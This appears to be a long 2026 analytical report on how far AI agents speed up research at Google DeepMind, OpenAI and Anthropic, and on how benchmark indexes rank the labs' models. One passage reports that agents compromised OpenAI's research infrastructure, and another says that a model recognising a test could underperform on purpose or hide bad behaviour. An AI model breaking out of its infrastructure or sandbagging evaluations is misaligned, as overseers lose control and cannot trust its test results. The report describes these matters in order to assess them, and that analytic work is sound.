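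3. It runs the new versions, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best versions that work correctly join the collection, and Gemini varies them again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with Gemini supplying the mutations and the evaluator selecting which survive. A search that always built on the highest-scoring program could get stuck on one mediocre idea. AlphaEvolve therefore also preserves variety, for example by keeping programs of different length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data.

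Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if its processors are idle, so a good rule balances memory and processor use. The new rule recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix operation in Gemini's architecture 23% faster, which cut training time for the models that use it by about 1%.

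The second gain shrank so much because the operation was a small part of the training run. Running it 23% faster saves about 19% of its time, so a 1% cut in the whole run implies that the operation took up only about 5% of the run. One per cent is still worth tens of millions of dollars when developing a model costs billions. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, labs gain another 1% about every two days.

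AlphaEvolve also needs a lot of human preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts using it for mathematics spent many months refining their goals, because they discovered important constraints only after seeing the system's first attempts. If the person writing the evaluator forgets a rule, solutions that break it can still score well. The evaluator also has to use little compute, because AlphaEvolve depends on a large number of attempts. It is therefore well suited to speeding up a known calculation, but much less suited to finding a successor to the transformer if every candidate needs a large training run.

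### Google's claims about Gemini

Google wanted better coding models partly to help build later models. In spring 2026 Sergey Brin told employees that stronger coding was a step towards self-improving AI and urged them to make Google's models the "primary developers" of its code.

Shao traces how Google's public claims then grew bolder over three announcements. In May, Google used the term "self-improvement loop" for two agents that built and played a game. In August, it described three agents helping to train a robotics model. When it released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, Google wrote that long-running agent loops had evaluated and refined the Gemini models themselves. Flash models need less compute to modify than Pro models, so success with Flash does not show that the method works equally well on a flagship model.

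In November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that self-improvement had led to Google DeepMind's recent jump in capability and its faster releases, Morris reports. He also promised that Google would never give up human oversight entirely. Elsewhere that month, he said that agents now control part of the compute for Gemini research and run their own experiments on it, and that he expects their share to rise.

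Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements for any of this. The agents could be using 1% of the compute or 40%, and he did not estimate how much progress Google would have made without them. The earlier bets he credits for Google's recovery may include automated research, but they may also include the push on coding. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the two, so his claim is plausible but very hard to test.

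### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki publicly predicted that the company would have AI able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and a system capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, according to The Information.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set and defined the target and judged its own success, and its data support the claim only if the definition is read generously. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A human intern may need help too, but tasks that take several days are presumably harder.

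In November, OpenAI published a second study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents finish a task with no help at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

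Agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a 79% success rate, but had only a 25% success rate at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The trend is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. For the September study, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. The success rate also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. It rises without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn which jobs agents handle well, and it understates improvement if researchers give better agents harder jobs.

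OpenAI's staff use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000 worth. By November, top researchers' bills had reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. However, Fortune (2026) noted that a few people run many agents at once while most are more hesitant.

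In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, three agents may spend a day failing at the same task.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of research work. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more training runs. One team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with faulty experiments because so few people came. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

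These figures make OpenAI's progress easier to judge than Google's, but they do not show that OpenAI is ahead, because Google may have disclosed less.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose AI makes 60% of a lab's work five times faster and leaves the other 40% alone. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 40 + 60/5 = 52, so the whole goes 1/(0.4 + 0.6/5) ≈ 1.9 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work *s* times:

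overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |

If AI agents do 60% of a lab's work, the lab would become only 2.5 times as fast even if the agents finished instantly. Extending AI to more kinds of work therefore soon matters more than speeding up the work it already does. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and slow progress.

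The formula assumes that research always needs the same mix of tasks, but in practice people change the mix. When code takes little time to write, a researcher can test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, found evidence of this at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had originally taken half their time and every project needed a fixed mix of code and other work, their code output could at most have doubled.

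Kwa therefore uses a more flexible formula, which raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of a researcher's time. With eight times the code and half the time spent coding, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The main doubt is whether eight times the code is worth eight times as much, since agents can be wordy and people ask them for things they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. Adjusting for wordiness alone lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the model and its conclusion.

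Faster researchers also still have to wait for chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, that progress rises with the speed of labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. Making researchers 2.8 times as fast therefore speeds up progress by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times. Researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. By the same rule, tripling a lab's compute speeds up progress by about 1.6 times, so automated research makes chips more valuable but doesn't replace them.

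Agents can also create bottlenecks. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training tasks in isolation. It brought the service back with much tighter restrictions, and reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. New security rules for Astra followed on 7 August. Over the next week, OpenAI's use of chips for reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

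### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Staff estimates of how much faster they work are an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up a lab's research. In a March 2026 Anthropic survey, the median respondent said AI had quadrupled their output. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of another staff survey in May and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also judged the evidence for a speed-up extremely limited and urged AI companies to do much better.

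METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay it.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its estimate mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast for well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if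 the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in progress, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. Kwa reached a similar figure from lines of code, but both estimates are so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence.

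Readers cannot fully check METR's judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. It was still free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

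METR's assessment is much better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's remarks or OpenAI's success rates, because it measures how fast the models improved and Anthropic did not write it. However, it covers only that lab. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use agents in broadly similar ways, so both have likely sped up somewhat, but nobody outside the two labs has published a comparable estimate of how much.

### How a gap grows and how copying limits it

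A modest difference in research speed becomes important if it lasts. Suppose two labs start level, and AI helps one make two months' worth of progress at the old pace every month, while the other makes one and a half. The faster lab will be ahead by six months of old-pace progress after one year and 12 months after two. If its better models speed up its research further, the gap will grow even faster.

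Copying limits how far the slower lab can fall behind. If it can adopt everything the faster lab knew three months ago, it can never be more than three calendar months behind. The faster lab makes six months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time, so the gap stops growing after the first year. But if the faster lab speeds up to four times the old pace, the same delay is worth a year of progress at the old pace. Faster research therefore makes secrets more valuable, even if rivals copy as quickly as before.

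AlphaEvolve shows how quickly a published method can spread. Other developers soon built open-source systems on the same principle, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. The basic method gave Google no lasting advantage, though these benchmarks did not cover Google's gains in its own data centres, which depend on access to its machines.

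Labs have responded by sharing less. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

An unreleased model is harder to copy than a method because rivals cannot test it. Kavukcuoglu said that the gap between Google's internal and public models was large before it released Gemini 4 Argon, shrank as more models came out, and could look very different again within two or three months. When the gap is large, a lab's researchers may have better agents than anyone outside can use. Copying probably still keeps OpenAI and Google DeepMind fairly close, since both have strong models and plenty of chips. But it works less well as more of each lab's speed comes from agents that only its own staff can use.

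### Release dates as a sign of self-improvement

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI, proposed a simple test that outsiders can apply. He argued that if AI can improve itself even slightly, labs that benefit should release models and products more and more often. He saw this happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the idea the next day by counting major models released since the start of 2023, leaving out minor updates.

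| Lab | Releases, early 2023 to June 2026 | Releases in the last year of that period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |

Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google's had stayed flat until a burst of releases that spring. The pattern fits what Mollick saw, but the counts are very small. OpenAI was ahead of Google by one model in the final year, so reclassifying a single release would erase the difference.

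SwiftAlerts also warned that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern. Money is a serious alternative explanation because revenue buys compute for more experiments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold.

Google's later releases make the test look even weaker. Google released four Flash models in 106 days that summer while repeatedly delaying its flagship, and then four Gemini 4 models in under seven weeks in the autumn. It would now count as a self-improving lab under Mollick's test, and Kavukcuoglu also counts it as one. But the four Gemini 4 models are versions tuned for different combinations of speed and depth, and Google could have released them together. Someone using SwiftAlerts' method could reasonably count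 them as four releases or as one. Their release dates are also weak evidence of how long the research behind them took.

The test can also fail in the other direction, because a lab with very capable agents may have to hold models back for safety, as OpenAI did with Astra.

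## Measuring which lab is ahead

Analysts mainly use three measures to rank the labs' models. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, Artificial Analysis averages nine tests that it chooses, and Arena asks people to vote between answers without telling them which models wrote them. The three often disagree about whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI is ahead, and none covers unreleased models.

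### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark has a short useful life, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. Ho and colleagues devised the method that Epoch AI uses to join old and new benchmarks together. They assume that the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

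Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 on their raw scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. The formula predicts scores of 93% for GPT-5 and 89% for GPT-4.5 on WinoGrande, an old test to which they assigned a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 2, it predicts 50% and 25%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of about 4 percentage points on WinoGrande and about 25 on the harder benchmark.

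The researchers had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. Two models can therefore be placed on one scale without having been run on the same benchmarks, as long as other models were run on both sets.

Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and now uses 41 benchmarks. Each model needs at least four results to get a score. Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive, so old scores change. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 in the data of 1 September 2026, but Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* listed it at 156 by November. GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 at launch to 169 over roughly the same period.

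The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did the reverse. A lab whose models improve mainly at image tasks will gain little on a scale with few image tests.

Some scores also come from the developers, who can choose which ones to publish. Epoch AI limits this problem by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but a lab can still tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Interconnects AI criticises the index for using simple, standardised set-ups. Customers often run a model inside a coding tool that its maker has refined for months, but the index does not measure the quality of such tools.

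Google DeepMind funded the research behind the method, but Epoch AI owns and runs the index independently, and there is no sign that it favours Google. In February 2026 the index ranked Google's new model lower than Artificial Analysis did.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests and takes a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on each of four kinds of work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1:

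| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce files for long business projects |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Complete office workflows across several apps |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer professional questions from long documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 15% | Change code in open-source projects |
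| Coding | Terminal-Bench | 10% | Finish tasks by typing computer commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Do the same for scientific tasks |
| Science | CritPt | 10% | Solve research problems with checkable answers |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer factual questions or admit ignorance |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer very hard academic questions |

GDP.pdf gives a model credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion, and AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a safety rule. Linford reported in October that 60% of the revised index came from hidden tests, which are harder for a lab to train for.

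AA-Briefcase has no simple right answers, so AI judges compare two models' work and the firm converts the results into a rating. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get the test score. An extra 100 rating points therefore add 5 percentage points to the test score and 0.75 points to the index. The judges are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, one from each leading lab. Using all three reduces the risk that the results favour one maker's style, but doesn't help if all three judges reward the same faults.

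Small differences between the top models' index scores mean little. CritPt has only 40 problems and makes up 10% of the index, so a model that reliably solves one more of them gains a quarter of a point. The index also consists mostly of English text. Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately, so some of Gemini's strengths barely affect its index score.

Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index every few months as models master them. In June 2026 it moved the index towards work by agents and replaced several tests with harder ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February and GPT-6 Astra scored 57 in November's version, but Epoch AI puts the two models 13 points apart. For long-run comparisons, the firm has added a Progress Index, which its *AI Trends*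 describes as an estimate from item response theory, the same family of methods Epoch AI uses.

### Arena

On Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site reveals the names afterwards. It then finds the ratings *R* that best explain all the votes, assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The ratings use a formula from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, and one rated 20 points above should win 53%. Reliably telling a 20-point lead from an even match would take more than 1,000 votes comparing the two models directly.

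Arena measures whether people like a model's answers to their own requests, which the other two cannot do. But a voter may not notice a wrong answer, particularly if it is long, friendly and well laid out. Arena's operators adjust for length and formatting, but no adjustment can reveal an error in a proof that the voter didn't follow. Most votes also concern short exchanges, while much of the competition in 2026 is over agents that work for hours.

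Labs can also adapt their models to Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the highest-rated version inflates the rating even if all the versions are equally good. If ten equally good versions have ratings with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. The study estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, which gave both far more opportunity than smaller developers to learn what voters like. Arena's operators disputed parts of the study. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes more cautiously that a high position may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

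Standard benchmarks also have faults. The same report cites a review that found that 2% of the questions in one widely used mathematics test were invalid, as were 42% in another. When the best models answer nearly all the valid questions correctly, their ranking can depend on the invalid ones.

### A year of scores

The table shows each lab's best model at the time. The Epoch scores up to August come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, so they can be compared with one another but may differ slightly from the scores published when each model launched.

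| Date | Instrument | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | Epoch | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 |
| Late November 2025 | Arena | Gemini 3 Pro, first | Behind Google | Behind Google |
| January 2026 | Intelligence Index 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 48 | GPT-5.2, 51 | Behind OpenAI |
| Late February 2026 | Epoch | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.0 |
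| Late February 2026 | Intelligence Index 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | GPT-5.2, 51 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 |
| Late April 2026 | Epoch | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Claude Opus 4.7, 155.9 |
| Mid-August 2026 | Epoch | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| September 2026 | Intelligence Index 4.2 | Gemini 4 Argon, third among labs | GPT-6 Astra, tied for first | Claude Fable 5.1, tied for first |
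| Early October 2026 | Arena | First | Behind Google | Behind Google |
| Late October 2026 | Intelligence Index 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon, first | GPT-6 Astra, 57 | Behind Google |
| Mid-November 2026 | Intelligence Index 5 | Gemini 4 Neon, slightly above Carbon | GPT-6.2 Astra, second | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Epoch | Third or lower | GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied for first | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 |

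The January scores come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, and the February ones from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Benaich reported the October Arena ranking.

Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch's index for 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025. A year after its release, Gemini 3 Pro ranked 55th of 240 models, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Short leads are normal. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led longest in that period, for a little over three months.

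Google's low point in the summer of 2026 came mostly from its own lack of progress. None of the models it released between late February and mid-August scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI's best score rose by more than five points. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* ranks the model ninth at its release in May. Gemini 3.7 Flash set a new Google record on 13 August, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had scored slightly higher a month earlier.

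Accounts of Google's recovery differ on when Gemini 4 Argon was released and how it ranked. Some date the release to 13 October, but Artificial Analysis published its assessment on 30 September, eight weeks after Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left. The earlier date is therefore the better one for Argon's debut, and the later one may refer to wider availability. The Artificial Analysis headline placed Google back among the top three labs, while FutureSearch reported that Argon entered the index in ninth place. These rankings are compatible because Artificial Analysis ranks models separately and Anthropic and OpenAI each had several, so Google was third among labs with the ninth-ranked model.

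Carbon ranked first in late October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but by mid-November both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had passed it. These rankings put its score somewhere between 57 and 65 on the current version. Neon followed by 18 November, and Artificial Analysis (2026) described it as a small gain over Carbon.

### From points to months

A lead in points becomes easier to interpret as the time the field usually takes to gain that many:

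months = 12 × points / points gained per year

Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 points, 5 more than GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a 5-point lead equals a little over four months of progress (12 × 5/14).

In the data of 1 September, Google's highest-scoring model is Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 157.1. That is 4.6 points behind OpenAI's best model, or about four months, and 5.4 points behind Anthropic's, or about four and a half months. Release dates give a more direct comparison with OpenAI, which passed 157.1 on 5 March with GPT-5.4 Pro. Google reached that score on 13 August, so by this method it was just over five months behind.

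Google caught up with OpenAI in about eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead of it on the Intelligence Index by the end of October. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so part of the improvement may reflect the new tests. OpenAI retook the lead over Google within about three weeks.

A 5-point lead represents less time when the whole field moves faster. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year, so a 5-point lead equalled ten months of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. Progress may have sped up again in 2026. The best score rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, a pace of nearly 28 points a year, at which Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra would equal about two months of progress. Some of that rise may come from refitting. But extending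 Epoch AI's old trend gave 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2's score was just below the top of that interval.

Another comparison also suggests that four months is too long an estimate for a 5-point lead. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. The long-run trend would put an 8-point gap at nearly seven months. At the 2 points a month implied by Epoch AI's figures, a 5-point lead amounts to two and a half months.

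The scores are also uncertain. The 90% range for Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8. If the errors for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 are about as large as Fable 5's and independent of each other, the true difference between the two models' scores could be 0.5 to 9.5 points. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of two weeks to eight months. The real range is probably narrower, because the models are scored on many of the same tests and share some of the errors.

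Even an exact conversion into months wouldn't predict when a rival will catch up. On 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 appeared, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. OpenAI closed a four-month gap that quickly because it already had a better model nearly ready. A lead in months measures the gap between two released models, and rivals have usually closed part of that gap before either model is released.

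### How the choice of test changes the winner

On 19 February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis ranked it first, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and six ahead of GPT-5.2, while Epoch AI ranked it third. The rankings differed partly because the highest OpenAI model in Artificial Analysis's ranking was GPT-5.2, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex two weeks earlier. The rest of the difference comes from the use of different tests and from chance, since the 90% ranges of the top models on Epoch's scale overlapped heavily. Either Google or OpenAI could defensibly have been called the leader that month.

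Two similar tests can also have different winners. Surge AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI, built GDP.pdf for long documents and GDP.xlsx for spreadsheets. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on documents with 33.2%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* shows Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon first on spreadsheets with 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3%. The document ranking predates Gemini 4, so OpenAI may no longer lead on documents. A bank choosing a model for its analysts would still learn more from the spreadsheet test than from either lab's overall index score.

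Arena, which ranks models by human votes, also differed from the benchmark indexes. In mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the Intelligence Index and roughly tied for first on Epoch's, but OpenAI did less well on Arena. In early October Google was first on Arena, but its best model was well down the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's models seem to gain most on long, difficult tasks with a checkable result, and most people don't bring such tasks to Arena. Google may also have learned better what voters like.

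The labs differ most of all in what their models do when they don't know something. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis asks 3,000 factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model did not answer correctly on which it guessed wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis published these rates in October and November:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
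|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of guessing would give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times, while one with Argon's rate would give one or two wrong answers and decline the rest. Declining instead of guessing is a recent strength for Google. Gemini 3 Pro guessed often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the rate by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder.

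A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining every question, so Artificial Analysis gives accuracy 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations 5%. Carbon earns about 4.5 of the 5 points for avoiding hallucinations, and GPT-6.2 Astra earns about 2. Since Astra still ranked above Carbon, it must have been more than 2.4 points ahead on the rest of the index. The importance of this difference depends on the work. A wrong guess matters little to a mathematician who checks proofs in Lean, but a doctor who looks up a dose and gets a wrong guess could seriously harm a patient.

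### Cost and effort

Users can now choose how long most models think, so a lab's best model has several scores. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low. That 14-point range is larger than the 8-point gap between Astra at maximum effort and Fable 5.2. Headline rankings use the highest setting, which many customers rarely pay for.

The cost of using a model depends on how many tokens it needs for the job as well as the price per token, so list prices alone are a poor guide. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index for about 40% of the cost per task. On a separate index of coding agents, it matched Fable for about 60% of the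 cost because it used fewer tokens than any other agent.

By this standard OpenAI was clearly ahead of Anthropic in September, even though their scores were equal. Google has competed on cost all year. Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place in February at less than half its rivals' cost, and Neon was slightly better than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. A lab with a cheaper model of the same quality can serve more users with the same chips or use more computation on each answer. Google is short of chips for its own researchers, so this advantage may matter more to it than a lead of a point or two on an index.

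### What released models hide

Every lab has better models than the ones it sells, at least for the weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The size of this gap varies. OpenAI's fluid-dynamics proof came from a stronger model than any OpenAI model that outsiders could test at the time. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer thought the strongest could be released safely. Koray Kavukcuoglu has said that Google's gap was large before Argon and then shrank. This evidence suggests that OpenAI had a larger gap than Google in late November, but it consists of anonymous employees' fears and a manager's remark, without scores for either lab's unreleased models.

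Safety work can widen the gap. At a rate of 14 points a year, OpenAI's two-week pause in August set its models back about half a point. Anthropic went further, pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If Anthropic falls in the rankings this winter, that decision may be the cause, rather than weaker research.

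Governments can also change which models the public may use. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and that they returned on 1 July. Fable 5, then first on Epoch's index, was presumably one of them. If so, for 19 days OpenAI had the best model available to customers, although the index still ranked Anthropic first. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

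An executive order that month also set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days of progress amounts to a little over one point at the long-run pace and more than two at the pace of late 2026. The ranking would stay the same if every lab waited equally long, but reviews of different lengths could easily reverse the order of two close rivals.

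Labs also decide what to report. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI highlighted scores of 98% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Scores this close to the maximum can't show how far Astra is ahead of another model that also gets near 100%. A company can also choose the benchmarks, the effort setting, the number of attempts and the rival models in its charts, even if every number it publishes is accurate. Independent testers make most of these choices themselves, but only after the release.

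### What assessors inside the labs could reveal

In autumn 2026, two of the three leading labs began letting outsiders work inside them for long periods. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

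Assessors would contribute most to the comparison by scoring each lab's best internal model on a common index and reporting the date it reached that score. If one lab had finished a 174-point model in July and another in October, a tie between their public models in November would hide the three-month gap. Assessors could publish these dates six months late and still show whether the labs released their models in the order they finished them.

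With access to training records, assessors could also check how many versions a lab tested before it chose the published scores, how much of an improvement came from longer thinking, and whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it, reports more signs of such recognition than in earlier models. A model that notices it is taking a test could do worse on purpose or hide bad behaviour, and outsiders who see only its answers would struggle to tell.

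Anthropic's redactions in METR's earlier report show the limits of such access, since a lab may want to hide its best internal score from competitors. The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements also do not cover Google DeepMind. Until outsiders can test the internal models of both Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the same way, they can compare the two labs' released models to within a few months, but not their internal ones.

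## How past predictions about the two labs turned out

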